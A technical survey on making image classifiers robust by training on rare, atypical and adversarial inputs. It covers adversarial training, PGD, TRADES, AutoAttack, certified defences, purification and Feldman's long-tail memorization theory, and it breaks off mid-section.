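# Training deep learning models on rare adversarial and atypical inputs to make them robust

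## The proposal and the terms it uses

A deep learning model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and often millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. An image classifier, for example, takes in the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers can do very well on ordinary pictures and still fail on unusual ones, and a person can often deliberately build a picture that makes a classifier fail. Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers on such inputs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) that networks are still far less robust than human vision after more than a decade of work.

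One proposal for improving robustness is to collect the unusual inputs that a model gets wrong, label them correctly, add them to the training examples and train the model again.

CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, includes a picture of a plate that looks much like an apple. Suppose a classifier that was not trained on this picture labels it "apple". Someone then labels it "plate", adds it to the training examples and retrains the classifier. It will very probably get this picture right now, because large networks can fit almost any label, even random ones, as Feldman and Zhang note in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). But it may still fail on other unusual plates, or on pictures of plates that someone has altered to fool it.

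The new picture may even do harm. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* that a network that learns to associate the plate's apple-like features with the label "plate" can no longer tell plates from apples. They found that odd pictures lowered accuracy on typical ones in adversarial training, which computes new attacks on the current model at every step, but they found no such harm in ordinary training.

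The labels do not have to come from a person. An attacker usually starts from an ordinary photograph, so the altered copy keeps the original's label. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) propose finding the closest ordinary pictures and copying their label when the original is unknown.

### Basic terms

Developers train the model on some of their labelled examples, the training data, and hold out the rest, the test data, to measure its performance. The loss is a formula that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label. Training lowers the average loss on the training data through many small adjustments to the model's weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly.

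An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a model err, while a person would still give it the correct label. Definitions vary. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as an ordinary picture. Many experiments use a narrower definition, given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). For a natural input x, an altered input x′ is a valid adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. Here D is a measure of distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make. For pictures, a common choice of D is the largest change to any single pixel. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, the most common budget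 is 8/255, which means that each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8, a change people often cannot see.

A budget of this sort covers one attack family, meaning one kind of change an attacker may make. Other families include rotations, patches stuck onto an object and rewordings of a text. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing. They crop the video or film a television screen to get past automatic copyright checks, and their viewers put up with it, so the changes do not have to be invisible. Carlini and colleagues accept that small pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend studying them, arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. However, success against small pixel changes is no evidence of success against a cropped video.

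Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would count only inputs for which no change within the budget causes an error, but nobody can try every change. Researchers instead run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. The published number is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack can lower. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the usual tradeoff, in which stronger attacks give tighter bounds but require more computation.

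A network can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues examined one with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy. Since any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for measuring robust accuracy over a range of budgets, which shows how quickly a model degrades as the budget grows.

An attack is unseen if the model's training included no examples from that attack's method or family. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test suite around this idea in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. An attack is adaptive if the attacker computes it anew against the defended model, with knowledge of the defence. The two properties are independent. If developers train a model on the output of an attack program and the attacker then runs the same program on the retrained model, the attack is adaptive but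 not unseen. Rotated photographs prepared years earlier may be unseen by a model trained only on pixel changes, but they are not adaptive.

An atypical example is a correctly labelled natural input, unaltered by any attacker, that differs so much from most of its class that a model fits it only by memorizing it. Feldman and Zhang estimate this with the memorization value, which measures how much more likely a model is to classify a training example correctly when that example is in the training set than when it is left out. Atypical examples are common as a group. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32% of training examples had an estimated value of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues estimated that around 40% were above a lower threshold of 0.15. When Feldman and Zhang looked at the pictures with high values, they found truly atypical ones mixed with mislabelled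 pictures and pictures that show nothing recognisable of their class. Anyone who selects training examples for being atypical will collect some of these too, which makes the labelling step important.

### Three meanings of "rare"

Writers on this subject call all sorts of inputs rare, and they mean at least three things by it.

An input can be rare in the sense that it seldom occurs in natural data. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, give stop signs as an example. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on a panel of lights. A driver should sometimes disregard one, for instance when it is printed on a shirt or when a traffic officer holds it upside down. Each case is unusual, but a car that drives long enough will meet some of them, so in principle one can collect such inputs just by waiting.

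Other inputs turn up only through deliberate search. *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, by Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, tested networks on a million handwritten digits with small random distortions and found that only about 2.2% caused errors. Random testing is nearly useless for finding a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding one. Instead of relying on chance, an attacker can follow the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss.

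Finally, an input may be rare because it comes from an attack family that researchers seldom study or that developers left out of training. This kind of rarity depends on what the training data already contain, and it disappears once someone adds attacks from that family.

An input can be rare in one of these ways and ordinary in another. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a road photograph for which a steering network correctly chose a left turn. The network chose a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker version of the same photograph. Dim road photographs are common, but it took a search to find one that makes the network fail.

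Researchers have studied small pixel changes more than any other attack family, so these attacks are not rare in the sense that an unusual attack family is. They are rare in nature, which hardly ever produces the exact pattern that fools a network, so an attacker must compute it. Such inputs are nevertheless numerous, because the network with 0% robust accuracy had at least one within the perturbation budget of every test picture that it classified correctly.

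NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a study of real attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are web pages that imitate a trusted site. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, which are ordinary edits that require no computational search. For a model trained only against small pixel changes, these edits would still be a new family of attacks.

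The distinction between atypical and adversarial inputs affects how far a result generalizes. If training on dim road photographs improves steering at dusk, that is evidence about natural variation, but it does not show what a determined attacker could do to the same network.

### Variants and origins

The proposal comes in several variants, which differ mainly in where the inputs come from:

- Developers can upweight atypical training data, so that odd examples already in the training set count for more in the loss.
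- In test-driven retraining, a testing tool searches for failures, and developers add these with correct labels and train again.
- Developers can add outliers, inputs that belong to none of the model's classes, and train the model to give no confident answer to them.
- For language models, developers can ask people to write text that the model gets wrong, and then train on that text with the right answers.

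Another source is a fixed adversarial set, adversarial examples that developers make once, against an earlier model, and then add to the training data. This resembles adversarial training, but adversarial training replaces its examples as the model changes, while a fixed set still reflects the earlier model's weaknesses.

Researchers have trained models on adversarial inputs since the modern study of them began. According to NIST, researchers had already fooled simple spam filters before two groups independently worked out, in 2013, how to compute adversarial examples with gradients. One of the groups, Szegedy and colleagues, coined the name and showed that the method worked on deep networks for images. They also retrained a network on adversarial images, which drastically reduced its error rate on them, as Thakur and colleagues report. They distinguished this from ordinary data augmentation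 (adding altered copies of training pictures) because adversarial inputs seldom occur in test data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster way to make the examples, which made it practical to produce them during training. In 2016 Rozsa and colleagues argued that the smallest change that fools a model is not the best one to train on, and used larger and more varied changes.

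Pei and colleagues approached the problem from software engineering. They argued that hand-labelled test data miss corner cases, much as random testing will miss a bug that only one input triggers. Their tool, DeepXplore, compares several networks built for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one is wrong, so a person doesn't have to check every input. They then retrained networks on the inputs the tool had found.

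By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had a more ambitious goal of building systems that withstand extreme events, including unprecedented ones. Their examples included stop signs and the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. They asked for "highly unusual but helpful data sources" and expected that more experience with unusual situations could make a system more robust. They also thought that research on attackers and research on rare natural events might merge, since a system built for the worst case may also cope better with chance events. They proposed these as research directions and offered no experiments to support either expectation.

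### Three questions for judging a study

A claim that retraining made a network "more robust" is too vague to assess unless it specifies the inputs on which the network improved. A model can improve on the inputs it trained on, on new inputs of the same kind, or on inputs of a different kind, and only the last two are of much use. Spratling (2023), in *Comprehensive Assessment of the Performance of Deep Learning Classifiers*, sorts test data into clean pictures, corrupted ones (blurred or compressed, for example), adversarial ones and pictures from classes the model does not know. Most studies measure performance on one or two of these types. The studies he reviews suggest that many defences against attacks do not help with corrupted pictures, and that gains on one type can reduce performance on another, as when a model made more robust to attacks becomes less able to reject unknown objects.

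Gilmer and colleagues consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker moves first, committing to a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender has a large advantage because it can collect the procedure's output and train on it. If the attacker moves second and computes new inputs against the retrained model, the defender has no fixed set of inputs to train on.

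Thakur and colleagues ran both versions of this test on a CIFAR-10 classifier. DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an input that alters a network's answer, fooled the original classifier 99% of the time. They added 50,000 DeepFool images to the 50,000 ordinary training images and retrained. The new classifier correctly classified 90.13% of held-out DeepFool images, but when they ran DeepFool on the new classifier, the attack still succeeded 99% of the time. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave nearly the same result. Retraining did work against a cruder attack that adds one fixed pattern to every picture, reducing its success rate from 82% to 13%.

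A reader who saw only the 90% figure would think the problem was nearly solved. This is why Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, and NIST describes a long history of defences that passed weak tests and failed stronger ones. Testing with adaptive attacks does not suit every case, though. Some attackers only crop and blur images, and an atypical plate involves no attacker. Robustness to natural oddities should be tested on a new set of unusual pictures that were not used to choose the training data.

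Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs (clean accuracy), as NIST notes. In the DeepFool experiment, clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.37% to 92.02%, but the retraining gave no protection against a renewed attack, so even that small loss was not worthwhile. Average accuracy can also hide losses in particular classes. If the retrained classifier recognises more plates but starts to mislabel apples, overall clean accuracy may barely change, and the loss will show only in the results for each class.

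## Adversarial training and the other established methods

Adversarial training recomputes its attacks as the weights change, so it avoids the weakness that defeated the retrained classifier in the DeepFool experiment. It is the most studied defence, so it is the natural baseline for a proposal to train on a collection of unusual inputs.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a different quantity in its place:

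min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. δ is the change to the input, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. For CIFAR-10, S is usually the set of changes within the 8/255 budget.

The inner part, the maximum, is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's problem of finding weights that keep that highest loss small on average. If the highest loss for an input is low enough, no allowed change to it can cause an error, whichever program the attacker uses. This is a more ambitious goal than resisting a list of known attacks.

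The promise holds only if someone finds the true maximum, and for a deep network there is no practical way to confirm this. It also covers only the changes in S. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) notes that robustness drops sharply even when the attacker merely measures the size of a pixel change differently from the developer.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses typical settings for CIFAR-10: ten attack steps of size 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. One training step then goes as follows.

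1. The program takes a batch of training images and adds a random change within the budget to each.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, keeps only the sign (up or down), and moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, the program moves it back to the limit. This is the projection.
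4. It repeats the second and third steps until it has taken ten attack steps.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and moves on to the next batch.

The attack steps fit in one line, where Π is the projection and α the step size:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x′, y)) )

Four steps in a constant direction would take a value from its starting point to the edge of the budget. The remaining steps let the attack correct its course, because the gradient changes as the image does. The method of Goodfellow and colleagues is faster because it takes a single full-size step, but networks trained against it often fail against attacks with many steps. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) notes more generally that training on one attack's output can overfit a network to that attack.

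To test how well PGD finds the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The searches ended in many different places but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated points with a far higher loss. The conjecture has held up fairly well for adversarially trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack is usually only about one percentage point higher than under a battery of attacks that needs much more computation.

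*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-18. After ordinary training, the network had 94.36% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 49.09% at a budget of 1/255 and zero at 4/255. After adversarial training, clean accuracy was about ten points lower, at 84.59%, but robust accuracy was 49.12% at 8/255. It fell to 11.97% at 16/255.

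### Why a fixed adversarial set can fail

A classifier with two weights can illustrate the effect of recomputing the attack. It multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight, adds the results to get a score, and labels the input "positive" if the score is above zero. If the weights are (2, −1), an input of (0.5, 0.2) whose true label is positive gets a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, so the classifier labels it correctly.

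Now an attacker may change each number by up to 0.3. The best attack lowers the first number, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative weight. This gives (0.2, 0.5), with a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the classifier makes an error.

The developer adds (0.2, 0.5) to the training data with the label "positive" and retrains. Suppose the new weights are (−1, 3). The original input scores 0.1 and the adversarial one 1.3, so the classifier gets both right. But the attacker can look at the new weights and reverse the direction of the attack, raising the first number and lowering the second. The result, (0.8, −0.1), scores −1.1. Under attack, the classifier is further from the right answer than it was before retraining.

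The weights (−1, 3) are illustrative and do not come from a training run. The perceptron rule, a classic way to train linear classifiers, adds a misclassified positive input to the weights, which would give (2.2, −0.5). No change within the budget makes that classifier err, because its lowest possible score is 0.19. Both sets of weights fit the two training points perfectly, so a developer cannot tell from accuracy on those points which one is robust.

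For a linear classifier, the lowest score an attacker can reach is exactly the original score minus the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights (−1, 3), an original score of 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, this is 0.1 − 0.3 × 4 = −1.1. Adversarial training in effect repeats this calculation whenever the weights change, so it would penalize (−1, 3) as soon as those weights appeared.

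A deep network has millions of weights and thousands of input values, so it can fit a fixed adversarial set in many ways that leave it vulnerable. Thakur and colleagues' DeepFool result is consistent with this.

### What TRADES changes

Mądry and colleagues' method adjusts the weights on altered images only. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced a variant called TRADES that gives clean accuracy a term of its own. They start from an identity. Robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can produce a wrong answer, is the sum of two parts:

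robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the boundary between two answers that an allowed change can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the model's prediction and D measures how much the prediction changes. As *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes, D is in practice the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and a few PGD steps find the change to the input that makes D large. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the second term rewards stable predictions around each input whether or not they are right. A larger β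 puts more weight on stability and less on clean accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two aims by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into strips as wide as the attack budget and alternating the labels from strip to strip. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can push any point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" is useless, but it is more robust because its error is 50% with or without an attack.

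The example proves that a trade-off can exist. It is weaker evidence about photographs, because in the example a perturbation within the budget can change the true label. A small change to a picture of a horse rarely makes it a picture of a deer, although the benchmark results below show that this does happen.

Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES reached about 57% robust accuracy in a setting where the defences in an earlier review had reached at most about 47%. It also placed first among roughly 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Bartoldson and colleagues still used it, with β = 5, for their strongest network.

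### AutoAttack and adaptive evaluation

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and developers who choose their own attack may choose a weak one by accident. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary classification loss and the other using a loss that stays the same if all the network's output scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random square-shaped changes, keeping those that help the attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

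Researchers use AutoAttack to evaluate models for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool there. According to *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard, AutoAttack improved on almost all the robustness evaluations in the papers that introduced the defences. This means it usually found adversarial examples that the defence's developers had missed.

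The gradient-free attack is included because some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. One way to detect it is to give a gradient attack an unlimited budget. The attack can then replace the image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading ballots, one network kept 16% accuracy in this test because the attack was failing.

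AutoAttack computes its changes against the defended model, but it uses the same four methods for every defence. A thorough adaptive evaluation also redesigns the attack for each defence. RobustBench points out that such evaluations take a lot of time and, by definition, cannot have a standard form. It therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts, runs AutoAttack on all of them, and invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Without those submissions, developers could end up with defences that withstand AutoAttack but few other attacks.

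The networks at the top of the leaderboard show why this matters. Amini and colleagues took networks that others had trained adversarially and added an operation called MeanSparse before each activation function (the simple non-linear step between layers). When an internal value is close to its average over the training data, MeanSparse replaces it with that average. Small changes to the value then don't affect the output, which blocks some attacks. The replacement also makes the gradient zero there, and the researchers acknowledge that this masks gradients.

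They therefore tested MeanSparse on the small ResNet-18 with two more attacks. Under Square Attack, which needs no gradients, MeanSparse raised robust accuracy from 57.37% to 60.30%. The second was an adaptive attack they designed to steer its changes away from the values MeanSparse would block. The unmodified network had 51.56% robust accuracy. With MeanSparse it had 53.89% under ordinary PGD and 53.56% under the adaptive attack, so most of the gain remained. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but it comes from one small network and one attack design, and the people who built the defence ran the tests. They did not report the adaptive attack on the large networks that hold the records.

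### Current results and their cost

The table gives the best results on the leaderboard, with and without MeanSparse. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so robust accuracies on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
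| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | Amini and colleagues |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 78.86% | 62.12% | Amini and colleagues |

These records are old for the field. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. Work on smaller networks continues. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for instance, reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 gained 4.99 points against a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

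Progress on CIFAR-10 has been steady but slow. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack and wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach". Seven years later, the best network still failed on a quarter of the test images under attack, even though researchers regard CIFAR-10 as a toy problem. The record on CIFAR-100 is 44.78%.

Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. WideResNet-94-16 has 94 layers and more than 316 million weights. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to make 300 million more and trained on 500 million samples, counting repeats. They used one real image for every seven synthetic ones. A smaller network with 79 million weights, trained with a better balance between network size and data, reached 71.59%.

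Extra images help partly because robustness on training images carries over poorly to new ones. Amini and colleagues measured this on another leading CIFAR-10 network, which was trained with attacks recomputed at every step. Under a strong PGD attack, it classified 93.44% of its training images correctly but only 73.87% of the test images. Without an attack, the figures were 99.15% and 93.27%.

The loss of clean accuracy is larger than a single result suggests. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.59 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.52 points on ImageNet and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gap shrank to 13.96 points when Bunzel kept only pairs with exactly the same design. Atypical training images may account for part of the loss, as Xu and colleagues suggest.

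Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a batch. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about 3 passes. Their adversarial step takes about 27, or nine times as many. Building the attack in ten PGD steps takes 21, and computing the TRADES loss and updating the weights takes 6. Training on a fixed adversarial set takes far less compute. If the set is as large as the original training data, as in the DeepFool experiment, it doubles the compute for each epoch, and the attacks have to be generated only once.

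More computing power alone will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained more than 200 networks of different sizes and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they equate to some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes that training methods don't improve.

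The ceiling on robust accuracy may come from the test itself. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered test images that the team's best network got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because too few of the four could give the original label. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others clearly looked like a different class. These images are within the budget, but they are not true adversarial examples. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small and the judges were not independent, but it suggests that the original label does not always fit an image that is within the budget. Preliminary results from the same team indicate that attacks during training also produce invalid images, in which case the network learns from some wrong labels.

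### Certified methods, purification and augmentation

Unlike adversarial training, certified methods prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer to a given input. The best known is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer has probability p, above one half, then no change of length less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter that answer. Length means straight-line distance, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of about 1.16, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. That does not cover all the changes usually allowed in CIFAR-10 tests, where moving all 3,072 colour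 values by 8/255 makes a change of length 1.74. The program has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. The answer may also be wrong, since the method guarantees only that it stays the same.

Other certified methods start with the range of values each pixel could take within the budget and calculate, layer by layer, bounds on the values the network could produce. If the correct class has the highest score throughout the final range, no allowed change can cause an error. The formula for the two-weight classifier is a simple case where the bound is exact. In a deep network the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify inputs that are safe. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Both kinds of certificate apply only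 to the stated budget and measure of distance, so neither covers an attacker who crops or rotates the picture.

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to clean the input first, for example by compressing the image and restoring it. It needs no retraining, but it offers no guarantees and has done poorly against adaptive attacks. An attacker can compute gradients through the cleaning step, or through a smooth approximation of it if that is impossible. If the cleaning is random, the attacker can average over many runs. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) tested several compression methods on ImageNet in this way. With JPEG, a ResNet-50 classifier was only 0.24% accurate at 8/255. The best results, about 21%, came from compressors that fill in realistic detail. At 4/255 the best compressor reached 39%, well below the 62.12% of the best adversarially trained network, although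 the two were tested with different attacks. Räber and colleagues also describe a purifier based on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise). Other researchers defeated it and proposed an improved version, but they tested that version only against the attack that had broken the original.

Adversarial training searches for the model's weaknesses, whereas data augmentation changes the training inputs at random. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the common augmentation techniques. Cutout blanks out a random region of the image, CutMix fills the region with part of another image and adjusts the label in proportion, and MixUp overlays two whole images. These methods take little compute and developers often combine them with adversarial training, but they offer no guarantee against an attacker. Random changes are a weak substitute for a search.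 In the two-weight classifier with its original weights (2, −1), only about 0.7% of random changes within the budget cause an error, whereas an attacker who follows the gradient finds such a change in a single step.

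## Theory of what rare examples can teach

Adversarial training and augmentation alter pictures already in the training set. A newly collected picture can show a kind of object that the set lacks. There is a mathematical argument that even one such picture can raise clean accuracy, but other theorems suggest that robustness requires more examples.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

Large networks memorize odd training examples, including mislabelled ones, and still do well on new data. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such memorization is necessary for the best accuracy when data have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data. Classical theory, by contrast, treats it as a fault.

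1. Each class is a mixture of subpopulations. "Plate" might include white dinner plates seen from above and round red plates that look like apples.
2. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so a training set of n examples contains many singletons, which are the only examples from their subpopulation.
3. The other training examples often give no reliable clue to a singleton's label, so the model can fit it only by memorizing the label.
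4. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, memorizing that label probably improves predictions on the whole subpopulation and adds about 1/n to accuracy. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the gain is close to zero.
5. Nobody can tell from a single example which of these cases applies. A model that is to get the useful singletons right must therefore memorize the useless ones too.

Feldman's formula for the memorization value of training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, is

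mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, training on S without example i]

Here S is the training set and h is the trained model. The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. If a network labels the apple-like plate correctly in 95% of training runs that include the picture and in 10% of runs that leave it out, the value is 0.85.

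The main theorem puts a price on failing to fit singletons:

average error ≥ lowest achievable average error + τ₁ × (average number of singletons the model gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over the frequencies it might have. τ₁ is then the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has turned up exactly once. Feldman works this out for a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tailed pattern in which the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. In a ten-class problem, a model that does not fit them loses about 7 points of accuracy, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

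### A worked example

Suppose the tail consists of 5,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/50,000, so that together they make up 10% of the data. A developer draws 50,000 training examples at random. The chance that a given subpopulation appears exactly once is

50,000 × (1/50,000) × (1 − 1/50,000)⁴⁹·⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.368

where the exponent is 49,999. About 1,840 of the 5,000 subpopulations therefore appear once. Each accounts for 0.002% of test inputs, so a model that gets all of them wrong loses about 3.7 points of clean accuracy.

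The chance that a subpopulation never appears is (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, also about 0.368. So roughly another 1,840 subpopulations are missing from the training set, putting a further 3.7 points at risk, and memorizing it does not help with them. The remaining 1,320 or so appear at least twice.

The missing subpopulations are the best case for collecting unusual inputs. Someone who knew which ones were missing could add one picture of each, 1,840 in all, and gain up to 3.7 points. Another 50,000 random pictures would reach only about 63% of them, for a gain of up to 2.3 points. The difficulty is knowing which ones are missing. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network may also handle some unseen kinds by combining things it has memorized separately, a possibility that Feldman's model leaves out.

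If we add 1,840 outliers to the training set, each from a subpopulation so rare that no test picture will ever come from it, the set has about 3,680 singletons, and fitting one reduces test error by half as much on average. Fitting them all still helps, because in this model memorizing an outlier doesn't worsen predictions elsewhere. Feldman shows that fitting a singleton also helps when labels can be wrong, as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other. But if the tail contains only outliers, with no subpopulations near a frequency of 1/n, ignoring the singletons raises test error by almost nothing. By this reasoning, training on bizarre inputs that will never recur helps little, however many errors they expose.

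The 3.7 points are an upper figure because they assume that the model always errs on a subpopulation whose singleton it has not fitted, and that fitting the singleton corrects the whole subpopulation. Feldman calls the link between an example and the rest of its subpopulation "coupling", and the theorem's penalty is proportional to the strength of this link. If coupling is half as strong, the penalty falls to about 1.8 points. Feldman proves strong coupling for some nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers, but gives only reasons to expect it for deep networks. The model also assumes that subpopulations do not overlap and that each has a single label. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), considers it unclear how far settings of this kind carry over to typical datasets.

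### Looking for the effect in real networks

Feldman and Zhang tested the argument by looking for training pictures that help with particular test pictures. They measured the influence of training example i on test example j, whose input and label are x′ⱼ and y′ⱼ:

infl(i, j) = Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, training on S] − Pr[h(x′ⱼ) = y′ⱼ, training on S without example i]

An example's memorization value is its influence on itself, or how much training on the example raises a network's chance of classifying it correctly. Measuring this for ImageNet by leaving out one picture at a time would take millions of training runs. "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" instead estimates it from 2,000 networks, each trained on a random 70% of the training pictures. For every training picture, the paper compares how often the networks trained on it classify it correctly with how often the other networks do.

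They found 1,641 pairs in which the training picture had a memorization value of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 points. The pairs involve 1,462 test pictures, and 1,298 of these depend strongly on just one training picture. In most pairs the two pictures look alike, as the theory predicts. Removing all the training pictures with memorization values of 0.3 or more lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by about 2.6.

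This is good evidence that single unusual examples can teach a network something about new inputs, but the effect is modest. The test pictures in the pairs make up only 2.92% of the test set, and the memorized pictures contributed only 0.8 points more accuracy than random ones. The experiment measured only clean accuracy, so it provides no evidence about robustness to attacks.

### Why robustness may need more examples

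*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) examines how many examples a robust classifier needs. In its Gaussian model, each input is a list of d numbers with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs cluster around a centre θ when y is +1 and around −θ when y is −1, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ on every number. The length of θ is about √d, so a typical entry of θ has size 1, and σ is a constant times d^(1/4).

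They proved three results, in which "about" hides constant factors:

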